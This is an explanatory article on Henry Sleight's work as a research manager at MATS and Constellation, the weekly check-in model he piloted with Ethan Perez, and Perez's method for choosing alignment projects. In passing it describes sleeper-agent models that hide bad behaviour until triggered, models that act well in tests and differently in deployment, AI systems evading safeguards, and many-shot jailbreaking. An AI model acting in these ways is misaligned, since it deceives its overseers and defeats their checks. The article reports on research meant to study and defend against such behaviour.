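# Henry Sleight's research management in the MATS program, with Ethan Perez and other mentors

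## Henry Sleight's jobs and how a MATS stream works

Henry Sleight is a research manager in AI safety, the field that tries to prevent advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. He built out and led the London side of MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars), a program in Berkeley and London that pairs people new to AI safety research with experienced researchers who mentor them. There he worked closely with mentors from Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, and especially with Ethan Perez. A research manager at MATS is a staff member who follows all of a given mentor's projects, helps the people working on them and keeps the mentor informed.

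According to MATS's *Anthropic* page for applicants, Perez leads a team at Anthropic that works on AI control (preventing catastrophe even if an AI system tries to get around its safeguards), robustness to attack and other safety problems. He earlier led work on "sleeper agents", models that hide bad behavior until a trigger sets it off, and on using debates between language models to make AI safer.

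### How MATS chooses mentors and scholars

MATS calls its participants scholars or, in later cohorts, fellows. A stream consists of one mentor or a small team of mentors and their scholars. Much of the public detail on how streams work comes from a retrospective that Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues wrote for MATS on the program's fifth round, in the winter of 2023–24. Sleight is one of its eight co-authors, though his contribution was editing particular sections. Perez was not a mentor in that round, so the retrospective's figures describe the wider program, not his stream.

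MATS chose its mentors first and then looked for scholars to suit them, mainly because the team thought mentors were the best judges of who could contribute to their projects. Funders' enthusiasm for the mentors also partly determines how many scholars MATS can afford. Prospective mentors filled in a form. The executive team then considered how far each applicant's research agenda might reduce catastrophic risk from AI, what trusted experts thought of the applicant, how much research and mentoring the applicant had done, and what the applicant would otherwise do with their time. The team could also accept a mentor with an unusual agenda for its "exploration value", the chance that it would open up a new approach.

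The team tried not to judge mentors in isolation, because a mentor's value depends on who else is working on similar or complementary problems. It also worried about its influence on the field, since a round had about 60 scholars, compared with roughly 500 technical AI safety researchers in total. That worry seems fair, because just over half of the final presentations that winter were about interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. MATS planned to reduce that share.

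MATS then decided how many scholars each mentor would get. It could not afford all the scholars its mentors wanted, so it allocated places according to how much one more scholar would add. An experienced mentor might get four scholars before a newer mentor got any, but a new mentor's first scholar could add more than an experienced mentor's eighth.

Of 429 applicants, 63 (about 15%) got in, but the rate ranged from 2.6% for the most selective mentor to 33% for the least. Many mentors set demanding tests. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, asked applicants to spend about ten hours on a small open problem and show him their progress. He took 30 people into a month of remote training, and ten of them went on to the main phase. At Perez's suggestion, MATS also paid the testing company CodeSignal to check applicants' general programming ability. Among the scholars who got in, 40% had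 perfect scores, compared with 15% of applicants, though MATS only had enough tests for a fifth to a third of each mentor's applicants.

### The main phase and the extension

The main phase ran for ten weeks in Berkeley, from January 8 to March 15, 2024. Halfway through, every scholar handed in a research plan. They had to name a risk from AI, explain how research could reduce it and propose a project to do so. Ten former scholars graded the plans. The phase ended with a two-day symposium, where scholars gave ten-minute talks to each other and to researchers from the Bay Area.

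The extension phase followed, from April 1 to July 19. MATS expected scholars to turn their projects into publications and rely less on their mentors. Fifty scholars applied and MATS accepted 36, based on mentors' endorsements, research plan grades and whether the scholar had found outside funding. About 20 of the 36 (56%) worked from the London Initiative for Safe AI, a shared office. Another 11% stayed in Berkeley and the rest worked remotely. Many scholars therefore finished and wrote up their projects in London, which was Sleight's part of the program.

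MATS has grown a lot since then. For Summer 2026, it announced its largest cohort yet, with 120 fellows, 100 mentors and a main phase of 10 to 12 weeks. The extension now lasts 6 to 12 months, up from under four in 2024. Another cohort ran from September 28 to December 4, 2026. In August, MATS said it had supported over 630 researchers, and it reports that 75% of its pre-2026 alumni now work in "AI alignment, transparency, and security". We can't tell from that figure how many of them would be working there without the program.

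### What differs between streams

Applicants to MATS now pick from seven broad tracks, such as Empirical, Theory and Biosecurity, and then apply to streams within them. MATS compares this to applying to PhD supervisors, and the streams vary about as much as supervisors would. Arthur Conmy, who evaluates interpretability techniques, meets his fellows as a group for an hour a week and likes to be closely involved in their projects. The Alignment Research Center, a small theory group in Berkeley, gives each scholar at least an hour a week with a mentor, and two or three hours is not unusual. Depending on the stream, the mentor assigns the topic or the scholar can propose one.

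Perez's stream is much larger than most. MATS lists eleven mentors for it, all at Anthropic, who share one application and often mentor projects together. Fellows hear project pitches at the start, spend about a week trying ideas out and then submit their preferences. Whoever pitched a project becomes its primary mentor and has the main say on its key milestones. Other mentors can join as co-mentors, and some get as involved as the primary mentor. The fellows on a project may also meet every day without a mentor.

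The stream has so many projects and mentors that no single mentor sees everything in it. Research managers fill some of that gap. They meet weekly with most fellows and mentors, track progress, help fellows get past obstacles, and assist with grant applications and deadlines.

### Why mentor time is scarce

A more basic reason MATS employs research managers is that good mentors have little time to spare. Rocket and colleagues quote the program's statement that "our limiting constraint is mentor time". The people best able to supervise a new safety researcher are usually busy with their own research. When MATS surveyed its mentors, 95% said that time spent on one more scholar would have come out of their own projects, and 20% said it would also have come out of their time with other scholars.

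The median scholar reported that their mentor spent two hours a week communicating with them (the average was three). If part of that time goes on setting goals, settling a disagreement between teammates or finding out why there has been no progress since last week, little is left for the research itself. Someone with less technical expertise than the mentor can do many of these jobs, and a research manager's role is to take them over. Perez and the MATS coordinator in London first tried this arrangement in autumn 2023.

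Scarce mentor time also explains why MATS is so selective. The team would rather turn away a strong applicant than admit a weak one, because a weak scholar takes up hours the mentor could have spent on research.

In the winter of 2023–24, though, money probably limited the number of scholars more than mentors' time did. Most mentors got fewer scholars than they had asked for because MATS was short of funds. The program cut its stipend to $30 an hour, from $40 the summer before, and this alone paid for about 18 more scholars. Freeing up mentors' hours would have given the existing scholars better supervision, or the mentors more time for their own work, but it would not have let many more people in that winter. Rocket and colleagues acknowledge this, and argue that better funding would change it. Once mentors have as many scholars as they can handle, any time that a research manager saves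 them per scholar makes room for another one.

As the program grew, the number of scholars per mentor fell from about three in the winter round to 1.2 in Summer 2026. The exact winter figure depends on whether one uses the retrospective's count of 20 mentors or its other count of 23. Many mentors now share projects, so the ratio is a poor measure of how many hours of mentoring each fellow gets.

### Sleight's career

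Most of the public information about Sleight's career comes from two short biographies, one on his site and one on the staff page of Constellation, an AI safety research center in Berkeley where he now works. They are consistent but give few dates.

Sleight writes on his site that he studied Classics (Philosophy) at Oxford and co-founded the Global Challenges Project before turning to AI safety. An aggregator profile describes him as an Oxford PhD student, but neither biography mentions a doctorate.

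Grant records confirm the Global Challenges Project and help to date it. The project grew out of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited time and money. EA Funds' *May 2021* (2021) grant report includes $84,000 to pay Emma Abele, James Aung, Bella Forristal and Sleight for a year to support effective altruism groups at universities, with Sleight working half-time. Buck Shlegeris, who evaluated the grant, attributed his enthusiasm mainly to the track records of Abele and Aung, so the report shows what Sleight was doing but is weaker evidence of how well he did it. By the end of the year the team had taken the name Global Challenges Project. Daniel, Hutchinson and colleagues, in *September-December 2021*, named Abele, Aung and Sleight as its leaders and reported a further $174,000 for the project, part of it for the university groups it managed.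 The project later ran three-day workshops on AI safety and biosecurity, and another organization, Kairos, took it over when the project's leaders moved on. It is unclear when Sleight left.

His next known job was at MATS. Constellation credits him with building out the London program, and Sleight says he led it and that it had 30 people. Only about 20 scholars from the winter 2023–24 round spent their extension in London, so he may have meant another cohort or included staff. Neither biography includes a start date. MATS had a program coordinator in London by autumn 2023, when the research management pilot took place. Sleight seems the most likely person, but Rocket and colleagues give only the job title.

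Sleight was also a fellow under Perez in the Astra Fellowship, Constellation's own mentored research program. There he was in the same position as the scholars he supported at MATS, doing research under a mentor. Astra paid the same stipend as MATS, $4,800 a month, and ran at the same time as the winter round of MATS, which would put his fellowship in early 2024. According to Constellation, he worked on model collapse, introspection, and jailbreaks and defenses against them. Model collapse is the way models can get worse when developers train them on the output of other models, introspection is how well a model can report on itself, and jailbreaks are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training.

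Sleight may have left MATS for Astra and come back afterwards, or he may have done both jobs at once. His name on the MATS retrospective for that same winter suggests he kept some connection with the program, but doesn't show what post he held then.

By 2025 he was a Technical Program Manager at Constellation and ran the Anthropic Fellows Program, with more than 15 projects under way at once. In *Hiring*, Sleight (2025) wrote that he had moved to California earlier that year on an O-1 visa, which the United States grants to people with extraordinary ability in their field. In August 2025 he was also recruiting research program managers for his own team, and he described the role as the kind of job that had helped him break into AI safety research.

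The Anthropic Fellows Program has a lot in common with a MATS stream, a way of working that Sleight already knew. Anthropic announced the program as a pilot at the end of 2024, offering 10 to 15 people six months of funding and mentorship, with mentor matching in March 2025. Fellows were not Anthropic employees, and Anthropic aimed for each to finish as first or joint first author of a paper. It based the program on about a dozen projects that its researchers had completed with outside collaborators over the previous year. One example it gave was a paper on debate between language models, apparently the prize-winning one that Sleight counts among the results of his London teams.

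The fellows program soon outgrew its pilot. Anthropic says it has had more than 200 fellows since early 2025. Fellowships last four months, over 65% of fellows have published work from their time there, and over 35% of those in past cohorts went on to work full-time at Anthropic. According to Anthropic's job advertisement, Constellation handles the applications and interviews and runs the workspace in Berkeley. Much of Sleight's job was therefore to organize research for a company that did not employ him. He also co-authored papers during these years, and ML Anthology's *Sleight, Henry* page lists 17 conference publications under his name.

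His title changed in 2026, and the newest version of Constellation's staff page lists him under "Special Projects" without describing the projects. It still includes him among the research programs staff, but Connor Smith and Peter Wallich now lead that team, which supports the Anthropic Fellows Program, Astra and a fellowship for OpenAI. Sleight's own site still has his title from August 2025, and no later position is known.

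## The weekly work of a research manager and what it was worth

Before MATS had research managers, it offered scholars a coaching service called Scholar Support. Scholars could book one-on-one sessions with a staff member to plan their research, become more productive, or get advice on careers and communication. The staff also took over some tasks from mentors, such as brainstorming. However, Rocket and colleagues explain that the staff mostly met with scholars and MATS's leadership, and rarely with mentors.

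This left a gap, because two scholars with the same mentor could see two different staff members, and nobody saw the whole stream. If both scholars were stuck because they had misunderstood what the mentor wanted, each staff member would hear about it once and might well take it for one person's problem. The mentor might not find out either, because mentors help decide who continues in the program, which gives scholars a reason to keep quiet when things go badly.

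### The pilot with Ethan Perez

In autumn 2023, MATS's program coordinator in London and Perez tried a different arrangement with Perez's extension-phase scholars. The coordinator met each of them every week, whether or not they had asked for help, and put four questions to them:

1. How is the project going?
2. What are the main bottlenecks?
3. Has anything changed in how much computing power you use or need?
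4. Do you have any feedback for Ethan this week?

Scholar Support had focused on things around the research, like time management, whereas three of these questions are about the research itself. The fourth let scholars pass criticism to a senior researcher through someone else, which is easier than giving it directly.

The coordinator, who now heard from every scholar in the stream and also knew what Perez wanted from them, then condensed the answers into a weekly report for him.

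Perez said the notes were adding "almost all of the value of my 1:1 check-ins" with scholars, and that he wished they had started sooner. He was one mentor judging a system he had helped set up, and nobody compared his scholars with a similar group who went without it. MATS was convinced, and for the winter round it replaced most of Scholar Support with what it now called Research Management.

The coordinator was very likely Sleight, though this is an inference. He ran the London program, and two first-hand accounts also fit him. One is a comment on the MATS retrospective by someone who used to write reports and send them "to Ethan". The other is a forum post, *Templates I made to run feedback rounds for Ethan Perez*, by someone who managed Perez's mentees first at MATS and then on the Astra Fellowship. Sleight's career matches both accounts, and few other people's could.

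An invented project shows how the weekly cycle works. Suppose two scholars, Ana and Tom, want to know whether a filter that blocks known jailbreaks also blocks new ones. On Monday, each talks to the research manager separately. Ana says the filter is nearly ready and she is waiting for Tom's collection of new jailbreaks. Tom says he has been working on the filter too, and thought Ana was collecting the jailbreaks. He also says that their computing budget will run out in nine days, and that he can't tell from Perez's comments whether they should test one model or three.

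The manager gets Ana and Tom together that afternoon, and Tom agrees to collect the jailbreaks. The manager can then write Perez a few lines saying that the team lost about a week to a mix-up, that they have sorted it out, and that he needs to choose between one model and three, since three would use up the budget. Perez can answer in a single message. The next Monday, the manager asks Tom how many jailbreaks he has collected.

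### What the weekly check-ins missed

Some things don't come up in a weekly conversation. *Templates I made to run feedback rounds for Ethan Perez*, almost certainly written by Sleight, describes his role on Perez's projects as "somewhere between a people manager and a research assistant". Perez had also asked him to organize feedback between team members, and for this he adapted what he could learn about Anthropic's own performance reviews.

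In a feedback round, everyone on the team fills in a form about each colleague. The manager sorts the answers into one document per person and shares it with that person and the project lead. About a week later, the two of them meet to clear up questions, choose what to work on, and agree on what would have to change for the team to want to keep working together.

He recommends doing this about a third of the way into a project, which he learned partly by getting the timing wrong. On the Astra Fellowship, he tried a quick version after two and a half weeks. Everyone, including Perez, spent two hours in a series of 20-minute conversations. They wrote down two strengths and two areas for growth for each partner, then discussed them. It helped at least one person with their communication, though others found it too early to have much to say.

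About a month later he came back after having Covid, and each team member told him they weren't sure where the project was going or what they were responsible for. He put off a full round because he thought the team needed more momentum first, and tried to relay the messages between them himself. When he ran the round, the team was two and a half months into a four-month project. He thought people could have shared most of their written comments with each other weeks earlier.

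In both of the full rounds he ran for Perez, someone came to him because writing the feedback had made them realize they couldn't cope emotionally with the project as it was. He had been meeting both people at least once a week and had already discussed with them the things that turned out to be the problem. This account, from the person who ran the check-ins, seems to me the best evidence of what a weekly check-in can't do. When a manager asks about this week's bottlenecks, people talk about those, and they may need a different kind of question before they consider whether they should be working this way at all.

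If Sleight did write the post, he was managing his team at Astra as well as doing research in it, even though he was a fellow there.

### What scholars and mentors thought it was worth

MATS surveyed scholars and mentors at the end of the winter 2023–24 main phase, the first in which most of them had research managers. Of the 56 scholars who answered, 92% had met with a research manager at least once.

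One measure was the net promoter score, which companies often use to gauge customer loyalty. People rate from 0 to 10 how likely they are to recommend something. The score is the percentage who answer 9 or 10 minus the percentage who answer 6 or less, so it ranges from −100 to +100. MATS also asked how large a grant people would have accepted in place of all their research management meetings, and how many extra productive hours they gained from the meetings.

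MATS had asked similar questions about Scholar Support after its summer 2023 program, so it is possible to compare the two.

| | Scholar Support, scholars, summer 2023 | Research Management, scholars, winter 2023–24 | Research Management, mentors, winter 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average likelihood of recommending it (out of 10) | 7.9 | 7.9 | 7.7 |
| Net promoter score | – | +23 | +7 |
| Median value | $750 | $1,000 | $3,000 |
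| Average value | $3,705 | $1,711 | $5,900 |
| Average productive hours gained | 22 | 21 | 8.9 |
| Median productive hours gained | – | 10 | 4 |

Scholars seem to have liked the new system about as much as the old one. The median value rose while the average fell, probably because a few people had put very high figures on Scholar Support. The comparison is rough, since the summer program was two weeks shorter and had different scholars. Research Management got the same average rating as Scholar Support, which counts in its favor because almost everyone took part in it, while Scholar Support was optional and used only by the 49 of 60 scholars who chose it.

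If the new model was better, it was mainly better for mentors, who had got little directly from Scholar Support. Some of them gave Rocket and colleagues examples. One switched from group meetings to individual ones because the scholars had asked for this through their research manager. Another, who was short of time, could deal at the next meeting with small problems that would otherwise have gone unnoticed until much later. Mentors rated the usefulness of time with their research manager at 7.3 on average, on a scale where 5 meant about as useful as whatever else they would have done with the time and 10 meant at least ten times as useful. All but one of the mentors who answered wanted to keep the same manager, and the other wanted a different one.

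But there were very few mentors. They valued Research Management at $88,000 in total and $5,900 on average, which implies about 15 answers, as does their total of 130 extra hours at an average of 8.9 each. With 15 people, a net promoter score of +7 means that promoters outnumbered detractors by one. About six mentors (40%) suggested that their manager could have more research experience. MATS still took this seriously, and said that research experience would be a key factor when it hired three or four more managers for the summer.

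I would not rely too much on the dollar figures either. Scholars who reported gaining hours valued each hour at $160 on average, more than five times their stipend of $30 an hour. Perhaps they were also counting benefits not measured in hours, like emotional support or better decisions. The grant they were asked about was also hypothetical, which makes it easy to give a high figure. The scholars' and mentors' valuations add up to about $184,000. At the Berkeley salaries in MATS's *Research Manager* (2026) advertisement, $130,000 to $180,000 a year, that would pay five to seven managers for the ten weeks of the program.

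A better test might be what would have happened without research managers. MATS asked scholars whether their mentors could and would have given them the same help. Only 7% thought their mentor would probably or certainly have given that help and done it better. All the mentors said they could have provided some of the value, but 57% said they probably would not have spent the time. These answers support the argument that research managers save mentors' time.

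Individual comments vary much more than the averages do. One scholar realized, after persistent questions about what was slowing them down, that they were almost constantly short of sleep. Another said emotional support mattered most, especially for a struggling teammate. An experienced researcher working alone didn't need help staying on track and thought the meetings were mostly a poor use of time. One mentor complained that the manager couldn't answer the scholar's questions about applying for the extension.

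All of this is self-reported, and the organization that collected the responses also provided the service. Sleight edited part of the retrospective. The survey also doesn't measure how good he was at the job, because it covered the main phase in Berkeley and Perez was not a mentor that winter. At most, it is evidence that the model Sleight probably helped to develop also worked for other mentors under other research managers.

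### Who should write the reports

The weekly reports started a small debate in the comments on *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, which MATS posted on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write. One reader suggested that managers should gradually stop writing the reports and help scholars write their own. Researchers have to be able to keep a supervisor informed and get what they need from them, which the reader called learning to "manage up", and scholars don't get to practice this if someone else always writes the update.

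A MATS staff member replied, agreeing that the skill was important and saying it was a main focus of the training for research managers, but objected that scholars have only ten weeks to finish a project. Scholars can learn to manage a supervisor elsewhere, the staff member argued, but would find it harder to get another chance to learn research from these particular mentors. The staff member suggested a workshop towards the end of the main phase, or doing more of this in the extension, when scholars are supposed to be getting more independent.

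The other reply, probably Sleight's, was more practical. He already spent a fair amount of time helping people prepare for meetings with their supervisors, and he used to have scholars edit his reports before he sent them to Perez. He thought Research Management was more valuable than Scholar Support because managers offered it to everyone in a stream instead of waiting for people to come to them with a problem.

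I think letting scholars edit the report is a good compromise because the report goes to their mentor, who judges them. Nobody in the exchange mentioned this, but if scholars think that anything they tell the manager will reach the mentor, they will be as guarded with the manager as with the mentor, and the check-ins will be much less useful. MATS had said it would summarize scholars' situations for mentors only with the scholars' consent, and editing the report lets scholars see exactly what they are consenting to.

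There is also a case against leaving the report entirely to scholars. One mentor in the winter survey liked getting updates from someone else as a check on anything the scholar wasn't saying directly, which a report written by the scholar alone can't provide. This matters more if scholars often hide problems from their mentors, but the survey has no figure for how often they do.

### The job in 2025 and 2026

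By 2025 the job had become broader and, at least in London, more centered on the scholar. In *About my Job*, Cameron Holmes describes working as a MATS research manager there that year, mostly with scholars in the extension phase. The core of the week was still a one-on-one meeting of about 30 minutes with each scholar to go over progress and well-being, plan experiments, set goals and prepare for the next mentor meeting. Follow-up work, such as commenting on drafts or helping with job applications, added about an hour per scholar, unevenly spread. Mentors still got a summary of the meeting notes, with anything sensitive taken out.

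In the pilot, the research manager's main product was the weekly report to Perez. Holmes instead thinks a manager is responsible mainly to the scholars, which sometimes means pushing back on their plans. Holmes found this hard, and came to think that too much encouragement early on could lead a scholar to run experiments that they wouldn't learn anything from.

The London team compared its members' strengths by asking how each would divide 15 skill points, as if designing a character in a role-playing game. Holmes, who had spent ten years in technology jobs in finance, gave six to managing people, four to supervising research, three to managing projects and two to life coaching. Others divided theirs very differently. In Holmes's experience, a manager often doesn't need a deep technical understanding of a project, because it can be enough to ask about priorities, collaborators and what the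 scholar is unsure of. But knowing roughly where the project fits in the field does matter.

Another London manager prefers to call the job "research coach". In this manager's view, the mentor and the participant talk only about the research, by default for half an hour a week, and the coach helps with everything else, from conflicts with teammates to career plans and sleep. The name fits the pilot less well, since most of the agenda there was bottlenecks and computing power. Henning Bartsch, another London manager, combines technical guidance with professional coaching, according to his MATS page. He spent three years as a machine learning engineer and has had a coaching practice since 2017.

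MATS's 2026 advertisement allows for all of these versions of the job. A research manager talks to fellows and mentors, gives feedback on papers, runs meetings and makes sure there is a realistic plan for finishing the project. Some join the research team in a supporting role, and a few have become co-authors of the papers they supported. Candidates can have expertise in theory, engineering, management or communication. They need two to five years of experience, which can be in technical research, governance work, mentoring or any of three kinds of management. People with no research experience can therefore apply, although some mentors had asked for managers with more of it.

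Constellation calls its equivalent a research program manager. When Sleight was hiring for his team there in August 2025, he asked for "experienced operators" who could design and lead research programs, were passionate about managing people and had experience supporting technical research or engineering teams. The job is broader than checking in with one mentor's scholars, but it still includes individual support. Peter Wallich, for example, both builds programs and provides research management to Anthropic and Astra fellows, according to MIT's *Peter Wallich* page.

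The people Constellation has hired have varied backgrounds. One research program manager spent seven years at Tesla and left as a chief of staff, another studied medicine, and a third led organizations working to reduce the risk of nuclear war. Connor Smith, who now co-leads the team, used to run engineering teams at software startups. Morgan Simpson, who leads the design of research management across the programs, had already done the job at two other AI safety fellowships, so by then people could make a career of it.

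## How Perez's group chose projects and carried them out

In early 2024, Sleight and Mikita Balesni interviewed Perez about how he decides what to work on, and Perez published the conversation as *How I select alignment research projects*. Balesni worked at Apollo, where he tested whether AI models can plan to do something bad later. Sleight was one of Perez's Astra fellows and was looking for a good way to fine-tune models (train them further on chosen examples) to resist attacks. On his site, Sleight recommends the interview as context for the projects he usually works on, but the method it describes is Perez's. Sleight said he was there to help the two researchers learn from each other, and he mostly asked questions.

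### Starting from a problem or from a result

Perez described two ways of picking a project. Working top-down, he starts from a problem and looks for a way to make progress on it. Working bottom-up, he notices that a technique seems to work, or that a model does something interesting, and pursues it with only a rough idea of what problem it might help with. He works out the rest during the project or afterwards.

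One of Perez's bottom-up examples was situational awareness, which includes whether a model knows that it is being trained or tested. A model that knows this might behave well in tests and differently once people are using it. Perez hadn't read deeply about the topic or ranked it against others. He knew that safety researchers cared about it, thought of a question that might get an interesting response from a model, and tried it. An experiment like this can take a few messages, so he loses little time if it fails. If it works, he can show other people the result when he asks them whether the direction matters.

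Sleight asked whether Perez could only work this way because he had good intuitions about alignment, in which case it might be bad advice for other people. Perez said that was fair, but he didn't think his intuitions were especially strong. He thought people had talked about many areas of alignment for a while without turning them into experiments, so anyone who found a way to do that could be useful. He added that it helped to work at Anthropic, where his colleagues were drawn to interesting problems.

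Later he said that junior researchers would probably do less well with a purely bottom-up approach unless a mentor gave them a good direction or checked theirs. Sleight's doubt was therefore at least partly right, because the method relies on someone's judgment, though it can be a mentor's or a colleague's.

Sleight also asked how much of Perez's recent work had been top-down. Perez couldn't give a number, because many projects are a mixture. His team chose to work on robustness top-down, since he expected jailbreaks to cause serious harm soon. But they didn't know whether to train the model to resist attacks, add a separate monitor or look at the model's internal workings, so they used early results to decide.

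Perez prefers to work bottom-up when many easy discoveries remain. Around the time of GPT-3, few alignment researchers worked on language models, and he needed only a day or two to find signs that a model could learn from written feedback. He thinks similar opportunities appear with every clearly more capable generation of models, and he encourages all his collaborators to play around with new capabilities.

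Perez leans towards a top-down approach when other people have already made the easy discoveries, or when developers need to solve a problem before they build more powerful models. It also suits projects where the hard part is deciding what is worth demonstrating. During the sleeper agents project, Evan Hubinger took a week to think about which kinds of misbehaving model the team should build, and Perez said this was partly how they settled on sleeper agents.

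### Testing an idea before committing to it

A bottom-up project often starts with about a day of experiments. Perez writes up the results and why he thinks they matter, shares the document with people inside and outside Anthropic, and uses their comments to decide whether to continue.

He also writes two-page plans that set out a problem, why it matters, a possible solution and the experiments he would run. He sends them to people whose views on AI safety he respects and to people who might know how hard the experiments would be. At this stage, he said, the most relevant criticism is often that the project wouldn't be very important even if it were extremely successful. He had learned a lot from such comments by Redwood Research, an AI safety organization.

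Slow feedback is one of his main warning signs. If an experiment takes more than a day, he can't run it overnight and look at the results in the morning. He considers it a red flag if an experiment takes more than a week, or if the first result needs a month of setup. Sometimes an idea is good enough to justify the time. He thought this was plausibly true of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses people's judgments of a model's answers to train it. But by default he would look for a simpler experiment that gives a similar answer.

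In his work on model-written evaluations, for example, he wanted to test whether models would say that they sought power or had other undesirable traits. He wrote some test questions by hand and sent them to Surge, a company whose crowd workers wrote more. The workers were good at it, but each round took about a week, and the task was harder than he had expected. He spent about 20% of his time on this while focusing on another project.

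One Friday, Perez told his collaborators that he would get language models to write the evaluations over the weekend. By the end of the weekend he had a set that worked and could make hundreds. This was so much more promising than his other project that he found it easy to choose between them. He picked this example himself, and people rarely bring up failed attempts in interviews, so it may not be typical.

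Something similar had happened when Perez was an intern at DeepMind, Google's AI lab. He was searching large collections of Google queries for questions that people couldn't easily answer. A colleague asked whether he had tried generating such questions with a language model, and sent him some right after the meeting. The team changed direction that week and eventually wrote a paper on using language models to find weaknesses in other language models.

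### Collaborators, reading and when to stop

Sleight asked Perez when he would give up on a project. Perez said a common trap is a project that keeps making some progress but never produces a clear result. People working on one tend to ask whether more work would be useful, and it nearly always would be. He finds it more helpful to ask whether another project would be better. It is also emotionally easier to leave a project for a more exciting one than to admit that it has failed.

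Balesni pointed out that this is easier for someone who already has a second project under way. Perez still advised most junior researchers to work on only one, because every project takes a fixed amount of time for meetings, reading and learning the code. He guessed that a first-time researcher who spends 20 hours a week on a project contributes close to nothing, while one who spends 30 hours contributes about ten hours' worth of work. By that estimate, a researcher who split 40 hours evenly between two projects would achieve very little, but would contribute at least 20 hours' worth by spending them all on one.

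Perez thought the benefits of working longer kept growing past 60 hours a week, when a researcher has the whole code base in mind. But in *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research* (2024), he warns that many researchers burn out and advises people to increase their hours only when it feels comfortable.

When Sleight asked how junior researchers could tell whether to switch projects, Perez suggested that they talk to people about other directions and perhaps write a two-page plan for one. If the direction looked good, they could pause their project for a week to test it.

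Sleight also asked how bad a project Perez would accept in order to work with an excellent collaborator. Perez didn't name a minimum, but he thought an uncertain project could be worthwhile if it meant learning from someone experienced. Some people had worked with Perez, disagreed with how he did research and discovered what they would rather do.

Sleight also asked Perez which of his early lessons had turned out to be wrong. Perez said he used to spend a month reading before he started a project, then decided that most papers weren't relevant and read too little. He now thinks the right amount of reading depends on the topic. Robustness, for example, has a large and useful literature, while in other areas he may find after a day of reading that he would learn more from experiments.

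Sleight said he had been nervous halfway through this answer because it had started to sound like the "classic rationalist" habit of ignoring papers, and he was glad that Perez's view was more nuanced. This is one of the few places in the interview where Sleight gives his own opinion about research.

### From first experiment to paper

Perez's written tips are more specific about how to test an idea. He recommends trying methods in this order, and skipping one only for a very strong reason:

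1. Send 10 to 100 messages to various models in a chat window, and improve the instructions as the models make mistakes.
2. Add between one and ten good examples of the desired behavior.
3. Find existing data and put in as many examples as possible.
4. Have the model answer many times and use another model to pick the best answer.
5. Fine-tune the model on examples.
6. Use reinforcement learning, which is slower and needs more computing power and more complicated code.

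Once a project is under way, he tries to keep experiments under about 16 hours so researchers can run one overnight, read the results in the morning and prepare the next one during the day. If an experiment takes too long, they can use a smaller model or test on 300 to 1,000 examples instead of the full set. Writing the paper usually takes another two to four weeks or more, partly because the researchers find they need more experiments to make their point.

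Perez asks the people he supervises to post an update after each full day of work, saying what they did, what they will do next and what is slowing them down. He may take up to a week to reply on Slack, but skimming the updates helps him notice when someone is stuck or working on the wrong thing. For the weekly meeting, he wants slides and a ranked list of next steps, because judging a list is easier for a supervisor than coming up with one. The research manager's weekly report gave him another way to spot problems.

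In a comment on the *Tips*, one of Perez's Astra fellows wrote that his collaborators at MATS and Astra underestimated the value of overcommunicating with him and booked too few meetings. The commenter had worked with Perez since about October 2023, around the time of the research management pilot, so he may have been Sleight, though other fellows could fit that description too.

A year later, John Hughes, a former MATS scholar working with Perez, wrote most of their guide to the practical side of this work, *Tips and Code for Empirical Research Workflows* (2025). The guide distinguishes "de-risk mode" from "extended project mode". In de-risk mode, researchers write quick, untidy code to find out whether an idea works at all. Perez spends about 75% of his time in this mode. He first tested many-shot jailbreaking, which fills the prompt with examples of bad behavior, in about 50 lines of code.

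If the idea works and the project grows, the team moves to extended project mode, where they reorganize the code, test it and review each other's changes. This takes time, but a bug in a large project can force them to repeat days or weeks of experiments.

Hughes and Perez also released two collections of code for scholars working with Perez and other Anthropic mentors in the seventh MATS cohort. One contains shared tools for tasks like querying and fine-tuning models, and the other has examples that scholars can copy when they start a project. Hughes and Perez thank Sleight and three others for feedback on the guide, but Sleight is not among the 13 people credited with the first release of the shared tools in Hughes, Paleka and colleagues' *[CODE] safety-research/safety-tooling*.

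### Would someone else have done it anyway?

One reader of the interview commented that they would not hold Perez up as an example of choosing good projects. As they understood it, he started with whatever seemed quick and easy and paid attention to what other people were talking about. They expected this to produce publications that got attention but had "basically-zero counterfactual impact". They thought someone else would probably have done similar work, and that it was unlikely to change how people thought about AI or built it.

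This summary leaves out the top-down half of Perez's method and the people he asks whether a project matters. But if those people share the field's current assumptions, their comments may not help much with the reader's main worry.

Perez replied that people who don't like his research shouldn't follow his advice on choosing projects. He acknowledged that the bottom-up approach was controversial on the Alignment Forum, a site for alignment research, but said it was less so among machine learning researchers. He argued that some promising research agendas get too little work, or almost none, so a team that works quickly and well might double the amount of good work on one of them. He agreed that the approach is wrong if the existing agendas aren't promising or already get more work than they deserve. He guessed that he and the reader partly disagreed about whether alignment is short of ideas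 or of people to carry them out.

In the *Tips*, Perez gives 70% of the weight in choosing collaborators to getting ideas to work quickly and 20% to driving the project's direction. With junior collaborators he puts even more weight on carrying out the work, since he often sets the direction himself. MATS uses the term "iterators" for researchers with this style, who are strong at experiments and build fast feedback loops.

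The essay *The Field of AI Alignment* argues that selection in the field favors people who do easy things, whether or not those are the right things to work on, though it acknowledges that they might be. It describes two hypothetical newcomers to MATS or a similar program. MATS seems vulnerable to this problem, because a scholar with ten weeks to impress a mentor has good reason to avoid a question that might take a year.

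If other groups often reached the same results independently at about the same time, the critical reader has a strong case. Perez writes in his tips that researchers are almost never really scooped, because so few people work on the same alignment problems. If that is true, it counts against the critical reader, although a project can also have no competitors because nobody needs the result. Better evidence for Perez would be an agenda that people had discussed for years but that progressed only after his team ran experiments, or a developer that changed its safeguards because of the team's findings.

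Perez's own examples give mixed support for the bottom-up approach that he wanted more people to try. Using language models to write test questions soon came to seem obvious, as he said of the DeepMind project, so other people would probably have started doing it before long. His team may have brought it forward by months, which is useful when models improve quickly. The sleeper agents project seems less likely to have happened anyway, but Perez gives it as an example of his top-down work, so it is weak evidence for the bottom-up approach.

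## The papers that came out of the work

dblp's *Henry Sleight*, a page in an index of computer science research, lists 19 preprints that he co-authored between April 2024 and November 2025. He is never the first author, who has usually done most of the work, or the last, who has usually supervised it. The 17 entries under his name in ML Anthology include repeats and come to 11 different papers.

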